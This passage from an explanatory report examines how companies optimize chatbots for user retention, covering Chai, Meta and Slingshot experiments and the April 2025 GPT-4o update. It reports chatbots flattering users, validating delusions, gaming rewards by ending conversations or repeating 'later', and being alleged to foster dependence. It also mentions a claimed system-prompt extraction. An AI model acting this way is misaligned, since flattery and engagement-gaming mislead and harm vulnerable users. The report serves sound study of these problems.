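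Telling the model that it could lose interest reduced the average error to about a fifth, but the model then made eventual buyers too reluctant. Chen suggests that models trained to be helpful have seen few examples of people gradually losing interest. A company that rewarded simulated retention would therefore get the least reliable signal about the people most likely to leave, and pressure would look more effective than it is.

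*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' success with real people on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. A company therefore can't apply a fixed correction to results from simulated users.

Simulations are still useful for finding tricks that a reward would encourage, and for roughly comparing versions before real people see them. Data on when real users leave can also make simulations more accurate. When Peng and colleagues trained their simulated user on game conversations, the correlation between the lengths of its conversations and those of real users rose from −0.46 to 0.74. Slingshot, the company behind Ash, has also built a user simulator.

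But a conversation contains very little of what determines whether someone returns next month. In the return model, a conversation gives some evidence about v, the value a user expects from another visit. Habit, the cost of leaving and the available alternatives depend mostly on the rest of the user's life. A language model can play someone in their fifth week with an assistant, but it has to guess how the first four weeks affected that person.

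## Live experiments on chatbots optimized for retention

Simulated users poorly imitate how people get bored and leave, so the most direct evidence comes from live tests on real people. Chai, Meta and Slingshot AI have published results from chatbots they optimized for return visits, or for quicker signals they hoped would stand in for them. Each company tested its own product, chose what to publish and benefits when users come back.

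### Choosing the best of four replies

Chai's app lets people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional heroes. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to make these characters more engaging. Chai started with GPT-J, an open language model that is small by current standards, and trained it further on novels. A reward model then picked the best of four drafts for each message.

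This method is called **best-of-N selection**, here with N = 4. It can only promote replies the model would sometimes write anyway. If a guilt trip appears in 1 in 1,000 drafts, users will see it in at most 4 in 1,000 replies, however highly the reward model scores it.

Each extra draft also adds less than the one before. If scores are normally distributed, the best of sixteen drafts is only about 1.7 times as far above the average as the best of four. At Chai, going from four drafts to eight lengthened conversations by 6.9%, and going from four to sixteen by 13.6%. But each doubling doubled the computation, and users dislike waiting, as an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

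Chai labelled the replies in its logs automatically. It trained one reward model to predict whether the user would continue the conversation. In a conversation with ten chatbot replies, for example, Chai might label the last two as failures and the other eight as successes. The final replies counted as failures even if the user left for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed. Chai trained a second model to predict whether the user would accept a reply or press a button for a different one, which Chai calls a retry. It trained a third to predict whether the user would continue without retrying.

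Chai then gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days. The table compares these groups with users of the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of ordinary users came back on day 30 (a made-up figure), about 13% of the users in the last row did.

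Rewarding continuation gave the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention, 12.1%. Discouraging retries hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention by 24.7%. The difference between these gains is probably real, but given the margins of error, the combined reward may be no better than the retry reward alone. These results are hard to reconcile with Irvine and colleagues' claim that longer conversations translate into higher retention.

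The difference is likely because people stop talking for many reasons, while a retry is a complaint about one particular reply. That can't be the whole explanation, because all three reward models reduced retries by about the same amount (8% to 9%). The length figures also leave out conversations with more than 100 messages, which Irvine and colleagues excluded because a few enormous ones would have dominated the average. If a reward led heavy users to exceed that limit, those conversations weren't counted.

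The gain in retention kept growing over the 30 days, so a test of only a few days would have understated it. But Chai reported nothing about loneliness, sleep or any other aspect of its users' lives. Someone may press retry because a character forgot its own name or because it declined to tell them what they wanted to hear, and the reward model learns to penalize both.

### Quicker signals

Companies have to wait to see whether users return, so they also look for reactions they can observe immediately. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested one such reaction, the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant.

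They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active between days 8 and 14. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who gave more hearts may simply have liked the product from the start.

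Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict when users would give hearts, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, putting a small weight on the hearts model raised the rate at which users gave hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The larger weight also lowered the helpfulness model's scores by 16%. The assistant became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in conversations such as role-play and relationship support.

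Meta had chosen hearts as a reward because they correlated with user retention. But users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so the assistant also learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and the assistant asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

The expected gain in retention was tiny anyway. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of replies, so a 28% increase would bring the rate to 0.128%. The odds of staying were 8% higher for every ten percentage points in that rate, so even if hearts caused people to stay, the increase would raise those odds by about 0.02%. Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to model, and list it as a signal to explore in future.

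Another Meta team combined several signals to train the model behind the characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of this model. The main reward came from paid raters, who chose the more engaging of two replies. To pick training examples, the team also used predictions of whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. The team found the signals from ordinary users too noisy to use alone.

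Meta tested each of the last eight versions on live users for seven days. It measured breadth, the share of days on which a person used the characters, and depth, how much they used them if they used them at all. Breadth is close to retention over a very short period. Seven of the eight raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Version 12 was the exception. The reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin, yet breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Its use of emoji also rose sharply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the chatbot toward replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

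Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, which most users probably welcomed. The share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. This increase could reflect warmth or flattery, and a seven-day count of active days doesn't distinguish between them.

### Thirty-nine predictions about the user

Slingshot's chatbot Ash offers mental-health support, so some of its users may be easy to harm, and some should eventually stop needing it. In 2026, Slingshot trained Ash on what users do later, including whether they return, using a reward with many parts.

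The company built a value model that estimates what a user will do after a given reply. It makes 39 predictions about 25 kinds of behaviour. Some are about events one, two or five messages ahead, such as the user complaining or gaining an insight. Others are about whether the user will return within one, three or seven days. A return counts only after a gap of at least eight hours.

Slingshot turned these predictions into a single score:

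score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₃₉p₃₉

Each p is a prediction, usually a probability, and each weight w is +1, −1 or 0. The version that reached users gave 26 predictions a weight other than zero. Fourteen added to the score:

- seven concerned progress, such as gaining an insight or having done something rewarding
- four concerned agreeing with Ash or appreciating it
- three concerned returning.

The other twelve subtracted from the score, including disagreement, complaints, requests for clarification and abandoning the session.

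Suppose, to simplify, that only four predictions count and Ash has drafted two replies:

| Prediction | Weight | Reassuring reply | Challenging reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| User agrees | +1 | 30% | 15% |
| User gains an insight | +1 | 5% | 15% |
| User complains | −1 | 1% | 3% |
| User returns within a day | +1 | 50% | 51% |
| Score | | 0.84 | 0.78 |

The reassuring reply scores higher, although the challenging one is more likely to produce an insight and slightly more likely to bring the user back. With equal weights, the predictions that differ most between drafts have the most effect on which draft scores higher. Appreciation could also count for more than agreement in Slingshot's score because the score included appreciation over three periods and agreement over only one.

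Scoring many drafts for every message takes a lot of computation, so Slingshot trained these preferences into the chatbot, a step called distillation. It had the chatbot write eight drafts per message in simulated conversations, scored them, and paired the best and worst draft for each message. It kept the 3,000 pairs with the widest score gaps. Slingshot then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the better replies more likely and the worse ones less likely, with a constraint that kept the chatbot close to its original behaviour.

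Distillation removes the built-in limit of best-of-N selection. In simulation, choosing the best of eight drafts raised the predicted share of users returning within three days by 2.4 percentage points, and choosing the best of 64 raised it by 3.7 points. Training the chatbot on pairs from the best-of-eight run raised it by 5.7 points.

### What worked on simulated users

Before choosing the 26 predictions, Slingshot compared ten sets of weights in simulation. For each set, the chatbot wrote four drafts and sent the highest-scoring one to a simulated user. A separate model then read the conversation and estimated the chance that the user would return within three days.

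Rewarding the three return predictions alone did little and was among the three weakest of the ten. One reply rarely determines whether someone opens an app tomorrow, so four drafts get nearly the same score and the choice between them is close to random.

Rewarding only the user's agreement did almost as well as the full mixture:

| Rewarded predictions | Predicted return | User agrees | User expresses vague distress | Words per user message |
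|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | +1.47 | +8.59 | −2.91 | −2.40 |
| The 26 Slingshot chose | +1.54 | +1.25 | −0.08 | −0.31 |
| All 39 | +1.98 | +3.66 | −1.32 | −2.12 |

The first three columns of figures show changes in percentage points, compared with sending a draft at random. Using agreement alone gave 95% of the predicted gain in returns achieved with the 26 predictions. Simulated users agreed with the chatbot in about 22% of exchanges instead of 13.5%.

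They also mentioned distress less often. Slingshot interpreted this as people disclosing less rather than feeling relief, because they also wrote shorter messages, expressed slightly fewer positive feelings and reported fewer insights. If a chatbot leads people to simply agree with it, they are less likely to tell it what is wrong. Williams and colleagues found a similar but stronger effect when they rewarded approval.

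The score that used all 39 predictions gave the highest predicted retention, but its weights penalized distress and long messages from users, so a chatbot can improve that score by getting people to talk less about their problems. Slingshot instead released the version with 26 predictions, which had lower predicted retention, after staff had read its simulated conversations.

The predictions of return behind these comparisons are rough: the model that made them was correct about 62% of the time on conversations outside its training data. Slingshot also compared simulated changes in the combined score with actual changes in 7-day retention for 43 pairs of versions it had tested live. The two moved in the same direction in 65% of pairs, which could be chance, and in 86% of the 14 pairs where both changes were clear. The difference between 1.47 and 1.54 is therefore too small to mean much, and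 the failure of the return-only reward in simulation does not prove it would fail on real users.

Broken chatbots also scored highly on the return predictor. One training method produced a chatbot that mostly repeated the word "later," which made up 70% of what it wrote. One simulated user replied, "Stop saying later and talk to me." The chatbot's predicted gain in returns was 7.0 points.

Slingshot also tried on-policy training, in which the chatbot learns continually from replies it has just written. This lengthened the typical reply from 99 words to 305, mostly by adding stock closing phrases, emergency resources and restated questions. The chatbot's predicted retention gain was 7.4 points, but the simulated users complained more often. Both chatbots had higher predicted retention than the DPO version, so a company that looked only at that measure would have preferred either of them.

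### Ash's live test

Slingshot tested the distilled chatbot against its existing one for three weeks, with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users who returned the next day was 2.15 percentage points higher with the distilled chatbot. The share who returned at least once within seven days was 2.60 points higher, or about 170 more people. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

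As at Chai, retention rose without a matching increase in engagement. Total active minutes per user fell by 3%, which could be chance, and sessions were 19% shorter, so a company that judged the two chatbots by time spent would have seen no improvement.

The simulation correctly predicted that returns within three days would increase, but it overestimated the gain, predicting 5.7 points when the actual figure was 3.1. Simulated users also agreed with the DPO version about 4 points less often than with the baseline, while real users agreed with the new chatbot more often than with the old one.

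Slingshot had AI models look for 22 behaviours in users' messages, taking one session from each user who had consented. After a correction for testing so many behaviours at once, five differences were statistically significant:

| Behaviour in the user's messages | Existing chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses a specific positive feeling | 9.98% | 11.88% |
| Agrees with Ash | 13.44% | 14.98% |
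| Appreciates Ash | 2.51% | 3.24% |
| Gains an insight | 9.20% | 10.15% |
| Reports doing something rewarding | 5.26% | 5.93% |

The increases in insight and rewarding activity are the most encouraging, because they concern the user's life outside the app or how the user understands that life, but the evidence for them is also the weakest. Both pass the significance threshold by less than the other three results, and neither had clearly changed in simulation. In a separate check, the AI models were much less consistent with one another on therapeutic behaviours like these than on whether a user was agreeing or complaining.

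Better retention could itself have caused part of the increase. If more of the sampled sessions in the new chatbot's group were return visits, more of those users would have had something to report since their last visit.

The increases in agreement and appreciation could come from flattery as easily as from better support. All 22 behaviours are the user's, so they aren't direct evidence of whether Ash had become more sycophantic. But flattery alone doesn't explain why more people reported having done something rewarding.

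Users expressed general distress about as often with the new chatbot (17.0% of exchanges) as with the existing one (16.4%), and the difference could be chance. Specific negative emotions were also about as common as before. It is reassuring that there is no sign people had started hiding their problems, but there is no sign of relief either. Messages to Ash are also a poor substitute for a symptom score, and Slingshot did not report whether the new chatbot changed users' depression or anxiety.

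Slingshot's experiments don't establish its claim that rewarding a chatbot directly for return visits hardly changes them, while rewarding a broader mixture increases them. The company tested the return-only reward on simulated users, using it to choose among four drafts without any training, but tested the mixture on real people after training the chatbot on it. No real users were given a chatbot trained on return predictions alone, so it's unclear whether they would have responded to one.

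There was a good reason not to test a version rewarded for retention alone. The simulations suggested that some of the simpler rewards would lead people to ruminate or to disclose less, and many of Ash's users are vulnerable. But without that version, the live test can't show how much the therapeutic parts of the score raised or lowered retention, or whether rewarding retention alone would have done harm.

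Three weeks is also short. In the earlier three-assistant example, the flattering assistant led the useful one after one week but had lost its lead by week four, so either flattery or usefulness could have raised the seven-day return rate.

### Eight rounds of prompt search

Slingshot had already been optimizing Ash for retention by rewriting its system prompt. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes eight rounds of this. In each round, AI agents searched recent conversations for recurring problems, wrote code to count them and drafted new prompts to fix them. Clinical experts decided which drafts could be tested on users. Slingshot then tested up to three of these against the current prompt for about 48 hours, mainly measuring whether users came back the next day. One run of the agents cost about $66, and the live test was the slow part of the process.

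Each winner replaced the current prompt, except in round 3, when nothing beat it. The other seven rounds produced these gains:

| Round | Change | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First prompt from the agents | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 2 | Pacing emotional depth in the first session | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 4 | Pacing depth and banning jargon | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 5 | Honest over agreeable | 5.1% | 2.6% |
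| 6 | Distinctive writing voice | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 7 | More variety between replies | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| 8 | "Active identity construction" | 6.5% | 2.5% |

Multiplying the measured gains together gives an increase of 29.4% in next-day retention. But this is too high, because of what statisticians call the winner's curse. When several prompts compete in a noisy test, the one that comes out on top has usually had some luck, and its measured gain includes that luck. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this by pulling each result toward the average of all 19 prompts they had tested:

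corrected gain = μ + b × (measured gain − μ), where b = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here μ is the average gain, 1.02%, τ is the estimated standard deviation of the prompts' true effects, 1.88%, and s is the standard error of the test. A noisy test has a large s and a small b, so the correction moves its measured gain most of the way to μ. In round 1, s was 5.00%, which gives b = 0.12 and shrinks a measured gain of 5.9% to 1.6%.

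The corrected gains compound to 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%. A gain of 13.2% would raise a hypothetical next-day return rate of 30% to about 34%. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing on their own. A company can therefore optimize for retention quite effectively through a series of tests, most of which look inconclusive on their own, as in the earlier calculation about choosing releases.

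Slingshot did not keep a group of users on the original prompt, so nobody measured the 13.2% directly. Multiplying the gains from each round assumes that a gain measured over 48 hours in round 1 was still there in round 8. If users liked each change partly because it was new, the real total would be smaller. Next-day retention across the whole app rose by 13.7% over the same period, but other parts of the app were changing too.

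Zhu and colleagues explain that Slingshot's policy forbids leaving users on a prompt the company strongly believes is worse. In these tests, the company based that belief largely on retention, which makes it harder to discover cases where the prompt that keeps more people using the chatbot is worse for them.

Slingshot rejected any prompt that did worse than the current one on automatic checks for safety violations or sycophancy, regardless of its effect on retention. In round 4, this ruled out a prompt that asked for brevity. Its effect on retention was acceptable, but 13.8% of Ash's messages were sycophantic with it, compared with 2.7% under the current prompt. Perhaps short replies left out the doubts and qualifications that longer ones would have included. The increase would have been hard to predict, and a test of retention alone would not have revealed it.

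Sycophancy stayed between about 1.6% and 2.7% across the prompts that Slingshot adopted. These figures come from an automatic detector, so flattery the detector misses could still have increased.

The "Honest over agreeable" prompt is the clearest sign that retention and honesty can go together. It had the largest corrected gain of any round, even though the test measured only whether people came back the next day, when flattery should work best. One prompt on one app does not establish a rule, and people who look for mental-health support may value candour more than people who want a companion to admire them.

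The final prompt also shows which behaviours next-day retention favoured, and most people would consider them an improvement. It tells Ash to let users decide how emotionally deep a conversation goes, to drop a subject when asked, and to give practical advice to people who want it. If a user's dog keeps peeing on the floor, Ash should discuss the dog and not suggest that the real problem is that the user's life is out of control.

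But the prompt forbids Ash from introducing deeper emotional themes the user hasn't raised. A therapist sometimes has to bring up what a client is avoiding, which may make the client less eager to return the next day but leave them better off in six months. A 48-hour test can measure any drop in return visits but ends too early to measure that benefit.

### Whether more use of Ash means more benefit

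Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that retention is a proxy for what they really care about. They chose it because the app records it automatically, while symptom questionnaires take effort and many users don't fill them in. They also argue that people have to return before Ash can help them much.

To support the choice, they cite *Engagement Phenotypes for a Sample of 102,684 AI Mental Health Chatbot Users* (Wolfe, Su and colleagues, 2026), which reports that people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire. The sample is large, but this correlation doesn't establish that using Ash more caused the improvement. People who are recovering may have more energy to keep using an app, and people whom Ash isn't helping may give up on it.

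The link looks weak in the study where its size is easiest to judge. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash for four weeks. Their average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 on a 0–10 scale, and their sleep and relationships also improved slightly on average. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may be the ordinary recovery of people who signed up when they felt bad.

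Users who were active on more days reported slightly better results. Ten extra active days in the month were associated with 0.27 points more life satisfaction, after accounting for each person's starting level. Days of use explained about 1% of the remaining differences between people, and the number of messages they sent did not predict changes in life satisfaction, relationships, sleep or leaving the house. Even if the extra days caused this entire difference, each would add only 0.027 points, so a small increase in return visits could hardly make people much more satisfied with their lives.

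Use was more closely related to how people felt about Ash. People who used Ash more, by all four measures, including the number of messages, felt more strongly that they and Ash were working toward shared goals. Use explained about 2% of the differences in that feeling. The feeling helps in ordinary therapy, but it could also come with growing attachment to the app.

The study includes only people who filled in a questionnaire at the start and again in week four, so it leaves out anyone who gave up early because Ash wasn't helping or because they felt better. Those included had used Ash on a median of 19 of 28 days. Van Swearingen and colleagues did find that users were no more likely than before to say they had special abilities that others lack, which gives some reassurance about one possible effect of flattery.

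*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* compared an AI app with a digital workbook in a randomized trial. CBT teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Symptoms fell by similar amounts in both groups, although people who engaged more tended to improve more. People who are improving may also be more likely to keep going, so a link between use and improvement does not guarantee that a more engaging product will make people better.

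Slingshot already has most of what it would need to find out. It randomly assigns users to versions of Ash, and the app offers a short health questionnaire every two weeks. Comparing the answers between versions would be a start, but people who had left would have to answer too, or the groups would no longer be comparable.

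## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a release chosen partly on return rates

Slingshot rejected one of its prompts because an automatic check found it too sycophantic, even though its effect on retention was acceptable. OpenAI had no such check in its release process in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company published its account a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In November, the New York Times published a longer account, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Its reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

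According to the Times, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had by then become an important measure for the team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. Engineers made many versions of the update, each with a slightly different training recipe, and ran A/B tests on live users with the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

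Before a release, OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it feels to use, which it calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and that it praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts differ on whether OpenAI overruled a specific warning or only a vague unease, but they agree that it gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' concerns.

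OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and complaints began at once. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More dangerously, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

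### The training reward and the release decision

OpenAI's explanation focuses on training. The company combines several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

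A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds w times the thumbs score to the main score, the flattering reply wins when

0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w

which means w > 0.5. A change that sets w to 0.3 leaves honest replies ahead. So does a different change with an equivalent effect. With both, w is 0.6 and flattery wins, although a test of either change alone would have found nothing wrong.

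A thumbs-up rates a single reply and doesn't depend on whether the user comes back. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that the company trained the model on retention. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

The system prompt may have contributed too. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt before and after the rollback. The earlier version contained an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which the later version replaced with one to be direct and avoid flattery.

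Return rates influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company's post-mortem lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, along with thumbs and side-by-side preferences, but doesn't mention return rates. According to the post-mortem, OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried it. The claim that HH brought people back more often therefore rests on the four employees cited by the Times, and nobody has published the figures. Users also preferred HH's replies, so OpenAI might have released it even if return rates had not risen.

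Both the training reward and the release decision seem to have been necessary for a flattering model to reach users. Training produced the model, and the A/B test then failed to reveal the problem. The test wasn't an independent check, because a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will look good in a test that counts them. Return visits could have been a more independent measure, but over a short enough period flattery raises those as well.

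The previous version dated from late March, so a comparison between it and HH could have lasted about four weeks at most, and probably lasted much less. In the three-assistant example, the flattering assistant took about four weeks to lose its lead over the useful one. OpenAI also withdrew HH within days, so nobody found out whether its users would have tired of it or grown attached to it.

The A/B result and the public reaction can both be accurate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If one in 10,000 hated the update enough to complain publicly, that would be 50,000 people. A test on 100,000 users would include about ten of them, who would barely affect the average, especially if most of the others were slightly happier.

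This case shows that A/B tests, automated evaluations and expert reviewers can all fail to stop a version that the company itself soon judges unacceptable. One case doesn't show how often they fail. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, and it hasn't published how sycophancy and return rates changed in the others. It would not have written a post-mortem about an update that brought people back by being more useful.

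### The restored version was sycophantic too

OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to the March version, which staff called GG. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the Times, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

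If each release is a little more flattering than the last, each A/B test starts from a more flattering baseline, and undoing one release removes only the latest increase. Slingshot's tests had a similar problem because it kept no users on the original prompt.

Some of the flattery probably began long before March. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal story *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that training on user feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They reported that it had also raised daily use, an increase that one person who worked on the model called a "wow" bump.

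According to the longer text of the Journal's story, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on which ones they preferred. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily in this way did hardly any better on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. People evidently liked something about the replies that the internal tests didn't measure.

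The Journal's sources say that this success led engineers to keep training later updates on user signals, despite warnings from some staff that overusing them could make the model unsafe. So popularity may have influenced the training as well as the releases, even if OpenAI never rewarded return visits directly.

Concern about reputation ended, within days, flattery so blatant that people posted it as a joke. GG, whose flattery was milder, remained the default for more than three months longer, until August.

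The Times writes that during the spring and summer, ChatGPT acted as an echo chamber for some people who used it for many hours a day. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases were reason to investigate the risk, but they don't establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused or how many a less sycophantic version would have prevented, since among hundreds of millions of users, some would have fallen ill while using any chatbot. OpenAI's own study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had found worse outcomes among the heaviest users, but that doesn't establish that heavy use caused them.

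### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over a long conversation. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

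OpenAI had also promised to change how it approves releases. It would add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some versions early, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. The last change directly addresses what went wrong in April, provided that someone is willing to block a version that users like. The new tests are less certain to help. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that training against sycophancy might teach a model to avoid it only "when it'll be obvious". The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' study had similarly passed standard sycophancy tests while encouraging vulnerable users' harmful plans.

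In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack who spoke to the Times, he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and warned that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" that spring to deal with sycophancy, according to the Journal.

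New sign-ups count toward the 5% goal, but OpenAI could also reach it without any. If people use ChatGPT three days a week on average, a 5% increase means about one extra day every seven weeks. Faster replies or a warmer personality might achieve that. The memo's target doesn't specifically favour flattery, but Turley thought the safer model wasn't connecting with people, which made warmth an obvious thing to try. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company has since let customers choose personalities such as "friendly" or "candid".

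OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times the company's argument that return visits are a sign of usefulness. HH complicates this argument, because more people came back each day to a version that the company withdrew. OpenAI could reply that a short test is unreliable and that return over many months would still indicate usefulness. In its first statement in April, it had promised to give heavy weight to "long-term user satisfaction". That would be a better target than thumbs-ups, but OpenAI didn't say in the statement how it would measure satisfaction, and users can be satisfied with an assistant while being dependent on it.

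The pressure increased in December, when Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had contributed to the problem in April. OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing, though outsiders can't check that balance. The company also had commercial reasons to keep trying to attract and retain users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays the Journal's report that ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that subscriber losses remained a problem.

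### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. When announcing the decision, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, it was 800,000 people. Only paying subscribers could choose GPT-4o, so the share was higher among people with access. Assuming one user in twenty was paying, about 2% of subscribers picked it on a given day, although it was no longer the default.

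Some users protested GPT-4o's retirement under the hashtag #keep4o. The campaign's press release, *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), called the retirement a "calculated breach of trust". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that others were trying to recreate the model. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, had analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first attempt to retire it, in August 2025. According to the Free Press Journal, she found that over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion. These are percentages of posts by people upset enough to write about the retirement, so they are weak evidence of how ordinary users saw the chatbot.

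People chose GPT-4o from a menu every day and paid to do so, which is strong evidence that they wanted it but not that it was good for them. Someone who wrote better fiction with GPT-4o and someone who had stopped seeing friends because of it would both have protested its removal. OpenAI said that subscribers had asked for the model back for creative work and for its warmth, and that their feedback shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The people most attached to GPT-4o therefore influenced its successors, even as fewer people used the old model.

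### The dispute over intent

OpenAI describes the sycophancy as a mistake, but several American states now allege that it was deliberate. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) called sycophancy a feature "designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". It cites the case of Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. According to the complaint, ChatGPT told Brooks that he would need a paid subscription to develop the theory fully, and he bought one immediately. Adler examined the logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

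Eight more states sued in October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, but they also present sycophancy as a way to increase engagement and build dependency. Some private plaintiffs go further. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (Tech Justice Law Project, 2026) alleges that OpenAI built a psychiatric profile of one man so that GPT-4o could find the right words to keep him coming back. Neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor the Times investigation describes a system that did this for individual users.

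The events that the Times and the Journal describe fall somewhere between an accident and deliberate manipulation. OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT more, some employees warned about the methods, and managers trusted the usage figures. The company could have been careless without anyone intending to create dependence.

No court has settled the matter. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits in the city as of 1 December. OpenAI says that it takes the states' concerns seriously and that ChatGPT now has stronger safeguards for minors and people in distress.

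The legal process may still produce better evidence about retention. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general has demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. Those records could include the A/B results for HH, and perhaps for the earlier updates that OpenAI did not withdraw.

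## Audits of deployed chatbots: what goes with longer conversations and delayed exits

Most chatbot makers keep such records and their training methods secret. Outsiders can still talk to the chatbots, or collect conversations from users, and look for behaviour that keeps people talking. It is harder to determine whether a company rewarded that behaviour or it arose some other way.

### Saying goodbye to a companion app

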